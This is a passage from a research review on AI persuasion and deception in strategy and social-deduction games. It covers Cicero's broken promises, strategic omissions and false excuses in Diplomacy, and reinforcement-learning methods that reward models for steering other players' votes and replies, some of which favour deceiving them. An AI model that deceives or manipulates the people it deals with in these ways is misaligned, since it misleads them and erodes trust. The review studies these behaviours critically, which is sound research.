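Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points in a game, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

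Cicero's opponents did not know which games included an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues withheld this partly because, in an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. The league also allowed only five minutes per negotiation round, which suits an agent that can write to six players without tiring. The researchers suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

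These results show that the whole agent played well, but not how much its messages contributed, because Cicero never played in the league without sending messages.

### Strategy or persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's strategy from its skill with words. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time the players knew that some opponents were bots.

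Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. That overstates its advantage, because it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. Supply centres are a better measure, and averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with 6.0 centres and the human players with 3.3.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its planner. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and hadn't already planned it. They also searched for broken commitments, meaning messages that promised a move the sender didn't make.

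| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that changed a move | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People's suggestions to other people worked about twice as often as Cicero's did. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per game for each seat it played, while a human player sent 107. About 8 per cent of both sides' messages contained a suggestion, so each Cicero changed roughly 1.4 moves per game and each human player 1.1. As in the contest with expert debaters, the agent may have compensated for less effective messages by sending more of them.

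Cicero was probably also less persuasive because the players knew they faced bots. By the end of a game they could tell fairly well which opponents were bots. They marked 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to each other, and someone planning to deceive an opponent is unlikely to follow its advice. Cicero's suggestions may have succeeded more often in the 2022 league, where it passed as human.

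The measure also counts only changed moves. If Cicero reassures a neighbour who had no plan to attack, and the neighbour leaves the border undefended as planned, the message doesn't count as persuasion, although keeping an ally calm is a large part of the game.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games without human players, in which three copies of Cicero could send messages and four could not. They compared full conversation, messages restricted to game moves, and random messages from old games. The restricted messages did best, adding 0.2 supply centres over random ones, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages therefore mattered little among copies of Cicero, but the copies were the hardest players to persuade, so the result may not hold for people.

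The evidence suggests that Cicero succeeds mainly through strategy. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". Further support comes from Meta's related agent Diplodocus, which plays a version of the game without messages and was strong enough that expert players borrowed its ideas. Cicero has not yet been tested with and without messages against the same human opponents.

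### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The essay *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a stronger claim from Mike Lewis, who worked on both Cicero and the earlier bargaining agents. He said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", since its messages match the moves it currently plans. The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, added that Cicero might change its planned moves but did not lie on purpose.

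Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of Cicero's games and disagreed. They argue that to commit honestly, a player must mean the commitment when making it and then keep it. They found that Cicero violated both conditions. Playing as France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when asked why, said it had expected Russia to attack first.

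Meta's account can explain such betrayals. Suppose Cicero plays France and its best move is to keep its fleet in port, so it tells England that it will stay out of the Channel. Germany then offers to join an attack on England. The planner recalculates, and the best move is now to enter the Channel. Cicero's orders therefore contradict a message that matched its plan when it was sent.

A person in that position could write to England again, but Cicero often didn't. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player on the Meta team, explains why in an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned something that would annoy another player, the language model drafted messages that were honest about it. The filter for strategic value then rejected every draft because a warning would help the victim, so Cicero sent nothing. Noam Brown, another developer,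 acknowledged in Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the agent sometimes "will strategically leave out information". So when an honest message had led to a false belief, Cicero could leave that belief uncorrected because correcting it would have weakened Cicero's position. That fits this report's definition of deception, even though no single message was a lie.

Cicero's promises also had little hold on its final move. It chose the move with the highest value of

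Q(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

where τ(a) now reflects what Cicero had said in its conversations. Suppose these make the promised move 99 per cent likely and an attack 1 per cent likely. The promise is then worth 0.003 × log(0.99/0.01), or about 0.014. If Q measures a share of the game's points, Cicero would break its word for a gain of 1.4 percentage points. Nor did it count the loss of trust as a cost, since Bakhtin and colleagues say that it did not model how its messages affected relationships over the rest of the game.

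In the most serious case that Park and colleagues report, Cicero, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was relying on this promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned against England before making the promise, so a change of plan doesn't explain it.

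The order of events rules out an innocent change of mind, but Cicero's design suggests that it may have deceived England without planning to. The planner chose moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model relied on an imitation model's prediction of what people would do. A promise to help if someone invades is mostly about later turns, so Cicero's plan controlled it only weakly. The language model had learned to write like human players, who make many such promises, sincere or not. The value filter would then have let the promise through because it made England less likely to defend itself. The transcript alone can't confirm this explanation. If it is right, Meta could truthfully say that Cicero did not intend to lie, even though its promise deceived England.

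Cicero's statements about the past were even less constrained. Zijlstra recalls that after leaving a player's message unanswered and making a hostile move, it often apologized and said it would have changed its orders if it had seen the message in time. He assumes it learned this from people who write the same thing after not answering. The excuse was false, and it worked "surprisingly well" unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. When a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player who asked that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That looks like imitation with no strategic purpose, though it also helped Cicero pass as human.

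These cases come from selected transcripts and one developer's memory, so they don't show how often Cicero deceived people. The counts by Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that it broke commitments about half as often per message as people did, but almost as often per seat in each game (1.3 times, compared with 1.4 for people). About half of the messages that their software flagged were not broken commitments, and the software could not detect silence or vague promises of alliance. Human players in the same games felt that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. But they were poor judges of lies, identifying only five of the 45 messages that people had marked as lies to one another.

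Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, while accepting that its developers had aimed for honesty. Meta's methods seem to have made Cicero mostly truthful about the orders it planned for the current turn when it wrote each message, but they did much less to prevent false impressions about anything else.

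An agent can deceive without language. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus had no language model, so reinforcement learning and planning were enough to produce the false signal.

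### Later tests of negotiating models

Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy, usually against other models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets almost any model play. In its standard test, which has no human players, the model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (p = 0.021). With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). The difference between the two leads could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that negotiation narrowed the gap. If it did, agreements with other powers may have held o3 back.

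*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern, also in games between models. OpenAI's o1 controlled far fewer supply centres with negotiation than without it, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. The models' messages almost always matched their stated objectives, and the deals they proposed mostly benefited both sides. *SPIN-Bench* attributes o1's decline to being overwhelmed by large volumes of messages. Cicero's language model may have avoided this problem because a separate planner handled the strategy.

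Instructions and fine-tuning can also change how models bargain. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompts alone turned models from cooperative to adversarial negotiators. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine bargaining situations, including monopoly and deception, and a dataset based on human preferences. Prompting or fine-tuning models with this data substantially improved their results. The benchmark measures how much an agent gains and how well its bargaining fits human preferences, but not how much it could gain when bargaining with a person.

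Negotiations between models cost little to run, so studies can include thousands of them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models, none with a human counterpart. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a large competition between autonomous negotiating agents that Vaccaro and colleagues held in 2025. Winning such a competition is evidence of skill against other agents, which may not carry over to people. In the 2017 experiment, the agent with both reinforcement learning and planning reached a deal in 94 per cent of its negotiations with the imitation model, but in only 57 per cent of those with people.

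## Games and debates among models

Most experiments that train a persuader by reinforcement learning use other models as listeners. Hidden-role games suit this work because the program running the game can score every vote. These experiments can show which rewards and added components make an agent more influential with other models, but few test whether people would respond the same way.

### Rewarding only the win

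In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill someone each night. Each day, all the players talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The other players, called villagers, win if they remove every werewolf. In Avalon, players vote on which team to send on a mission, and a hidden evil side tries to make the missions fail.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small open models on six social deduction games. The model being trained controlled one player, whose role changed from game to game, and fixed models controlled the other players. The model in training received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

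The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the learner's win rate reached 88 per cent during training but ended at about 38. In Avalon, it started at 23 per cent and ended at 39, but averaged only 25. The clearest success was in Secret Hitler, where the learner's final win rate was 63 per cent. But it had averaged 61 per cent throughout training, so the game may simply have been easy to win.

The result of a game is poor evidence of how good any single message was, and an excellent message in a lost game gets a reward of 0. A message affects the result only if it changes another player's mind, that change alters a vote, the vote alters who leaves the game, and that departure decides the winner.

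Suppose a good message raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. If the difference has to be twice its standard error, it would take about 5,000 games with each message to distinguish the good message from an ordinary one by wins alone. If the same message raises the chance that another player votes for the intended target from 30 to 40 per cent, about 180 votes with each message are enough. With five independent voters per game, that is 36 games with each message.

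The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has a further difficulty with wins. It plays a group of games under similar conditions and gives each one the score

(R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

where R is the reward. It then makes everything the agent wrote in a game more or less likely according to that one score. If every game in the group ends the same way, all the scores are zero and the agent learns nothing. An agent that wins 10 per cent of its games would lose all of a group of eight 43 per cent of the time.

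The Assassin role in Avalon supports this explanation. If the evil side fails to win through the missions, the Assassin can still win by naming Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained separate agents for four roles, again rewarding only wins, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its result often depends on one decision at the end, so the reward is a fairly direct measure of that decision. The Assassin also learned to say very little during the game, so it got better at winning without becoming more persuasive.

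### Rewarding votes and approvals

The researchers then rewarded influence directly. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of the game, they trained the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the Werewolf's team. The Minion chose a target other than the Werewolf, and its reward depended on whether the other players voted for that target and spared the Werewolf. This usually requires making an innocent player look guilty, so the reward favours deception.

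In Avalon, the trained agent wrote one message about a proposed team. The other players voted once without seeing the message and again after reading it. The agent's reward depended on the second vote and on how many votes had moved in the intended direction. This comparison would need a control group if the listeners were people.

The table shows the change from the first 20 training steps to the last 20, apparently in percentage points.

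| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that spared the Werewolf | Team approvals going the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The first column could exaggerate the Minion's influence, because the Minion chose its own target and could raise its score by picking someone the others already suspected. The second column avoids this problem, and it shows large gains for only the first two models. DeepSeek-7B's gain also affected the results of the games, raising the Werewolf team's win rate by 48 points.

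The differences between models may be mostly luck. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times on the Minion's task, votes for the target rose by 7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3 points. That range is almost as wide as the range across all five models. The approval results are more consistent, perhaps because the agent had to sway a single vote on a proposal already under consideration.

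In the largest experiment, one model controlled every player on a side. Its reward combined naming the hidden roles correctly, moving votes in the intended direction and events such as removing a werewolf. Its win rate as the villagers rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent in the nine-player game.

Two problems weaken the comparison the researchers use to argue that rewards for reading and influencing other players work where a reward for winning does not. First, villagers win by removing werewolves, so a reward for removing one is close to a reward for winning. Second, the earlier experiment trained a single player whose role changed, which is much harder than coordinating a whole side.

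It is also doubtful how much of the improvement was persuasion, because most of the players who had to be convinced were copies of the same model. Copies can learn a convention, such as voting with whoever speaks first, that would have no effect on anyone else. In a later test, the trained villagers won between 72 and 96 per cent of their games against nine other models playing the werewolves, but the allies they had to persuade were the same as before.

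In a separate task, models learned to identify hidden roles from transcripts, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from 55 to 78 per cent. The researchers describe DeepSeek-7B's curve for this task as a "placeholder" until a stable run is complete. Their opening list of models includes Llama 3.1 8B but leaves out DeepSeek-7B, which had the largest gain in steering votes.

### Whether learned deception works on a new opponent

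*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compares how well the two sides' skills carry over to an opponent that was not used in training. After 180 training steps, the win rates had changed as follows:

| Side played by the trained model | Against Gemma-3-27B | Against Qwen3.8-27B, new to it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 44.4% to 61.1% | 40.8% to 57.2% |
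| Hidden players | 51.9% to 74.4% | 37.5%, no change |

The majority side learned to accuse specific players and vote for hidden players more often, which should help against any opponent. The hidden side seems to have learned what Gemma would believe. Because the test used only one new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, the result could also mean that this model is hard to fool by any method. Still, the result is consistent with that of the 2017 bargaining agents, which learned tricks that worked on their training partner but not on people.

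Longer training made this specialisation worse. Past 180 steps, the win rate rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent in the training games but fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent in games not used in training. Over the course of training, the share of speeches in the training games that reused a stock template rose from 9 to 18 per cent.

### Planning influence without training

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also tested whether instructions could help the villagers in Werewolf without changing the models' weights. They told the villagers to keep a written estimate of who the werewolves were, to plan the effect each message should have on others, or to do both. The table gives the villagers' win rates.

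| Model | Neither | Infer roles | Plan influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

All five models did best with both instructions. If the instructions made no difference, the chance of all five beating the first column would be about 1 in 32. The individual figures are less certain. If each comes from 100 games, as most of the round percentages suggest, Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 13 points has a margin of error of about 13 points.

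Planning how to influence other players without also inferring their roles seems to have hurt Qwen3-4B, although the fall in its win rate from 21 to 12 per cent could be chance. The researchers' explanation is plausible, because a villager who persuades the others to remove a suspect helps the werewolves if the suspect is innocent, and most players are. An agent that argues more forcefully without better information may therefore only spread its mistakes. Adding the instruction to infer roles raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 12 to 34 per cent, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

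### Rewarding the next player's reply

Votes come only at the end of a discussion. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) further shortened the delay between a message and its reward by rewarding each message for its effect on the next player's reply. The name comes from an economic model in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond.

Their agent keeps its usual language model, which may be a commercial one, and adds a second model called the refiner. For each turn in the training data:

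1. The main model writes a draft message.
2. It also writes three replies that it would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not.
3. The refiner, a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, rewrites the draft in eight ways.
4. A larger Qwen model calculates how probable each of the six replies would be after each version.
5. Training makes the refiner more likely to write the versions with the highest rewards.

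The reward for a message u is

Σ log P(wanted reply | u) − Σ log P(unwanted reply | u)

Suppose a werewolf wants one reply from the next player, "I also suspect Anna", and doesn't want another, "I suspect you". If one version of the werewolf's message gives these replies probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, its reward is log 2, or 0.69. If another version gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.005, its reward is log 6, or 1.79. The rewards differ clearly even though neither reply is likely, and they can be calculated without finishing the game. This reward changes how the refiner writes, whereas Cicero's filter for strategic value only rejected drafts.

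Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the refiner by adding it to existing agents and playing 500 games of each type, with players drawn at random from a pool of agents. ReAct is a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The other agents in the table are stronger and were designed for each game.

| Game and agent | Hidden side wins, without refiner | With refiner | Majority wins, without refiner | With refiner |
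|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, ReAct | 79.0% | 82.1% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Werewolf, LSPO | 72.8% | 84.2% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Avalon, ReAct | 16.0% | 30.9% | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| Avalon, Strategist | 27.0% | 35.2% | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| One Night Werewolf, ReAct | 40.0% | 39.6% | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| One Night Werewolf, RL-ins. | 47.4% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

The refiner helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It added an average of 6.7 points for the hidden side and 3.2 for the majority, so it seems to have helped more when the agent had to deceive. In Werewolf and Avalon, though, each agent was on the hidden side in only about 170 games, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. Only LSPO's gain in Werewolf and ReAct's gain in Avalon clearly exceed that.

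The researchers also trained refiners with half of the reward removed. They added each one to ReAct and played it against plain ReAct, with a whole team using the same agent. These are the average win rates over both sides:

| Reward | Werewolf | Avalon | One Night Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refiner | 49% | 44% | 48% |
| Avoid unwanted replies only | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Encourage wanted replies only | 64% | 58% | 60% |
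| Both | 70% | 61% | 61% |

Without the reward for making wanted replies more likely, the refiner didn't help. An agent can make a particular accusation less likely in many ways, such as changing the subject, but most of them don't help it win. To make a useful reply more likely, it has to steer the conversation in a specific direction. Removing the other half of the reward, for making unwanted replies less likely, lowered performance by at most six points, which could be chance with 100 games per figure.

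The refined messages also became longer during training, which the researchers regard as a flaw. Part of the gain could come from saying more instead of choosing better words.

### Persuading by choosing what to reveal

None of these rewards depends on whether a message is true. Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, describes how much a speaker can influence a listener without making any false statements.

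In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. A judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, tells the judge how it works and must report the result truthfully.

An investigation that reveals nothing leads to no convictions, because 30 per cent is below the judge's threshold. One that reveals everything leads to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always gives an incriminating result for a guilty defendant and gives the same result for three innocent defendants in seven. The share of cases with an incriminating result is then

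0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of those defendants are guilty (0.3/0.6 = 0.5), so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

No investigation could do better with this judge, because the judge's belief has to equal the starting belief of 0.3 when averaged over all the possible results. If a share c of cases ends in a belief of at least 0.5, then 0.5 × c can't exceed 0.3, so c is at most 0.6.

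The judge in this example isn't deceived, because they know how the investigation works and 50 per cent is the correct probability given its result. A judge who wrongly thought the investigation never incriminated innocent people would become certain of guilt and be wrong half the time. People listening to a language agent are usually like this second judge, because they don't know how the agent selected its facts. A selection that would be harmless to a fully informed listener can therefore mislead them, as GPT-4o's true statements in support of conspiracy theories did.

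Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design training for a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The model argued for claims from debating websites and similar collections, and a fixed Llama 3.1 8B model played the listener. After each argument, the listener chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. The persuader's reward was how far the listener moved toward support.

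The average rise went from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 after it over three rounds of argument, and from −0.01 to 0.03 with only one round. The gains may have been larger over three rounds because the persuader could use earlier replies. The trained model was still far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that moved the same listener by 1.27 points without special training.

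Cheng and You present this as persuasion by strategic disclosure rather than deception. In their examples, the trained model gives more information and expresses its confidence more carefully. But in the theory, the prosecutor has to tell the judge how the investigation works and can't lie about the result. The reward here depends only on the listener's final position. The experiment therefore shows that the reward makes a small model somewhat more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the model learned to persuade honestly.

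### Predicting the listener's objections

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) gave the persuader more information about the listener during the conversation. The name stands for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader, where theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think. The method adds two parts to a model with 3 billion weights. One has the persuader list objections to the claim it is defending. The other is a small classifier that uses the conversation to predict how strongly the listener agrees with each objection. The persuader receives the objections and predictions before it writes.

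For the free buses, the list of objections might include parking charges for drivers and crowding on the buses. If the classifier predicts that the resident cares about parking charges but not crowding, the persuader can address the charges in its next message.

The listener in these experiments is a model, and models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite. Han and colleagues therefore asked about both, on a scale from 0 to 4, and calculated agreement as

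S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A listener that answers 4 to both gets 0.5, the same as one with no opinion. When a message raises agreement, the reward is the increase divided by the largest increase that was still possible. Going from 0.25 to 0.50 earns 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, while going from 0.75 to 1 earns 0.25/0.25, or 1.

The table shows the average change in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuaders trained only against Qwen2.5-7B.

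| Persuader | Listener | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | With the two added parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

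Removing the two parts lowered the Qwen persuader's score by 2.9 points on average and the Llama persuader's by 2.6. The drop was nearly five points with the listener used in training, but much less consistent with the others. The Qwen persuader did better without the parts when paired with the Llama listener. With Phi-4, ordinary reinforcement learning left the Qwen persuader worse than before training, and adding the two parts only brought it back to its starting level.

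Han and colleagues report in their abstract that ToMAP outperformed GPT-4o by 39.4 per cent, based on average scores of 17.5 points for the Qwen version and 12.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had no training for the task and none of the added parts, so comparing the last two columns is a better test of whether modelling the listener helps.

Fine-tuning each model on its own successful conversations added only 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama. Training models to imitate successful conversations also did little to make them more persuasive in the British studies with people.

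In some debating systems, several agents retrieve evidence, write speeches and criticise one another's drafts. A win before an automated judge doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. To find out, researchers have to run the system without the retrieval or the extra critics, just as removing ToMAP's two parts showed what they contributed.

### Measuring lies separately from wins

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined how much agents lied and whether the lies helped, which a high win rate for the hidden side doesn't show. The study used 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a crew carries out tasks on a spaceship while hidden impostors kill its members, and the survivors hold meetings to vote out suspects.

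The impostors gave slightly more explanations and denials than the crew did. They mostly misled by equivocating (giving vague or evasive answers) and rarely told outright lies. An impostor who has just killed someone in the engine room might say "I was moving around that side of the ship" instead of claiming to have been elsewhere. Agents equivocated more when other players pressured them, but this rarely improved their chance of winning. Agents that are already losing probably attract more suspicion and so equivocate more, which would hide any benefit. Still, the study found no evidence that agents who deceived more won more often.

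*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports something similar for agents that bid against each other for work. These agents often deceived even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of GPT-5's deception from 0.64 to 0.78, but its win rate stayed below 12 per cent. The most successful group of models won 80 per cent of the time without permission and 66 per cent with it. These results show that allowing deception gave the agents no advantage. The paper also concludes that controlled deception works better than frequent lying, but the results don't quite establish this, because permission to deceive may have changed the bids in other ways.

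Another approach is to measure how hard an agent's deception is to detect. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia and then gave the transcripts, without the roles, to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo identified the mafia less accurately in these games than in games between people. Kao takes this as a sign that the models deceived better than people. But all the players in the model games were GPT-4o, so the mafia may have been harder to identify because everyone sounded alike. People might also notice clues that GPT-4-Turbo missed.

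Win rates also depend on how good the other players are. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) separates these influences with Mini-Mafia, a four-player version of the game. After a fixed first night, a mafioso and a detective who knows the truth each try to convince a villager. The probability p that the mafia wins follows

log[p / (1 − p)] = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at disclosing the truth and v the villager's skill at detection. If m and d are equal, the mafia wins half the time. If m is 0.5 higher and v is 2, the right-hand side is 1 and the mafia wins 73 per cent of the time.

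Ten models can fill the three roles in 1,000 ways, and the formula predicts the results of all of them from only 30 numbers. On games not used to fit the formula, its predictions had 76.6 per cent lower squared error than a random baseline.

The name "detection" is a little misleading, because v measures how strongly a villager responds to the difference in skill between the two speakers. This helps only if the better speaker is honest. When the mafioso is more skilful, the formula predicts that a villager with a higher v will be fooled more often. The benchmark's deception score is also calculated from who won, so it measures success at deceiving, not the number of lies.

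*Lies We Can See* (2026), which presents a three-dimensional version of Among Us, cites a 2023 study of a similar murder game called Hoodwinked. In that study, stronger models deceived more effectively mainly because they argued more persuasively during discussion, not because they acted differently. Together with the results on equivocation and bidding, this suggests that persuasive skill explains the hidden side's success better than the number of lies it tells.

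### From model listeners to people

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues asked evaluators to rate complete nine-player Werewolf games played before and after training. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, and from 1.21 to 2.38 for strategic correctness. The average rating for how human the play seemed rose less, from 1.64 to 2.00, and that increase could be due to chance.

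These ratings measure only perceived persuasion, and the raters knew everyone's role and could see the villagers' private plans. It is also unclear whether all the raters were people. The paper describes them as invited human participants, but it also refers to a "scalable evaluator" and repeats the analysis without one opponent because of an overlap with "the evaluator model family". If a model rated the 74 matched pairs in the "scalable evaluation", only 15 of the 89 ratings for each version came from people.

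Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran a more direct test in which sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents from the pool. The refiner raised ReAct's win rate from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent and LSPO's from 41.3 to 44.1. Each agent appeared in about 80 games, so both gains are well within the margin of error. The volunteers also voted against the refined agents less often. For LSPO, the rate fell from 0.54 to 0.39 times per game. This hints that the training carries over to people, but six of the seven players in every game were models.

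The choice of listener can matter more than the training. Cheng and You tested their persuaders on three models of similar size and found very different changes over three rounds:

| Listener | Untrained 3B persuader | Trained 3B persuader (PPO) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

With Llama as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 looks six times as persuasive as the untrained 3B model, but with Mistral it looks only about a third more persuasive. The untrained model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. A researcher's conclusion about how much more persuasive DeepSeek-R1 is would therefore depend on the listener, and the researcher would not know which listener responds more like a person.

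Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 of the conversations and judge the Llama listener's responses. These readers found that its opinions generally changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. That makes Llama a believable listener, but it doesn't show that people would have changed their opinions as much.

The model listeners in the ToMAP experiments also responded to persuaders differently from people. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights moved them by 10.6 points on average, while the untrained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights moved them by 12.4. In the British studies, which tested people, persuasion rose clearly with size among open models.

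People differ from one another too. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make model listeners imitate several known ways in which people depart from Bayes' rule. One of these, from the economist David Grether, can be written as

odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. A perfect Bayesian has α and β equal to 1. Someone with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and above 1, too much.

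The formula shows why the listener matters in the prosecutor's problem. The prosecutor's best investigation produces evidence with a strength of 7/3, but a judge with β of 0.5 who sees it believes guilt is only 40 per cent likely and acquits every defendant. The table shows the best result the prosecutor could get by adapting the investigation to each judge, with α at 1.

| Judge | β | Innocent defendants incriminated | Conviction rate |
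|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts too little | 0.5 | 18% | 43% |
| Bayesian | 1 | 43% | 60% |
| Reacts too much | 2 | 65% | 76% |

An agent that trained only against the Bayesian judge would therefore fail completely with the first judge and miss convictions with the third.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues built their test from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They gave models the evidence in stages and told them which rule to follow. Large models broadly followed the rules, but small ones often didn't. Even large models given the same rule reached different verdicts. When the rule was Bayesian and the evidence against the defendant came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 55.5 per cent of cases after the first stage and Llama 3.3 70B in 84.9 per cent. The models also convicted more often if the strongest evidence came early, although the order shouldn't affect a Bayesian who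 has heard all the evidence.

Small models followed the rules better after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching the belief the formula predicted. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error on parameters outside the training range fell from 0.237 to 0.175, where beliefs range from 0 to 1.

The researchers then trained persuaders against a mixture of simulated listeners. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian listeners, and the advantage held when GPT-5-mini was the listener. In the researchers' examples, the persuaders trained on the mixture had learned to anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

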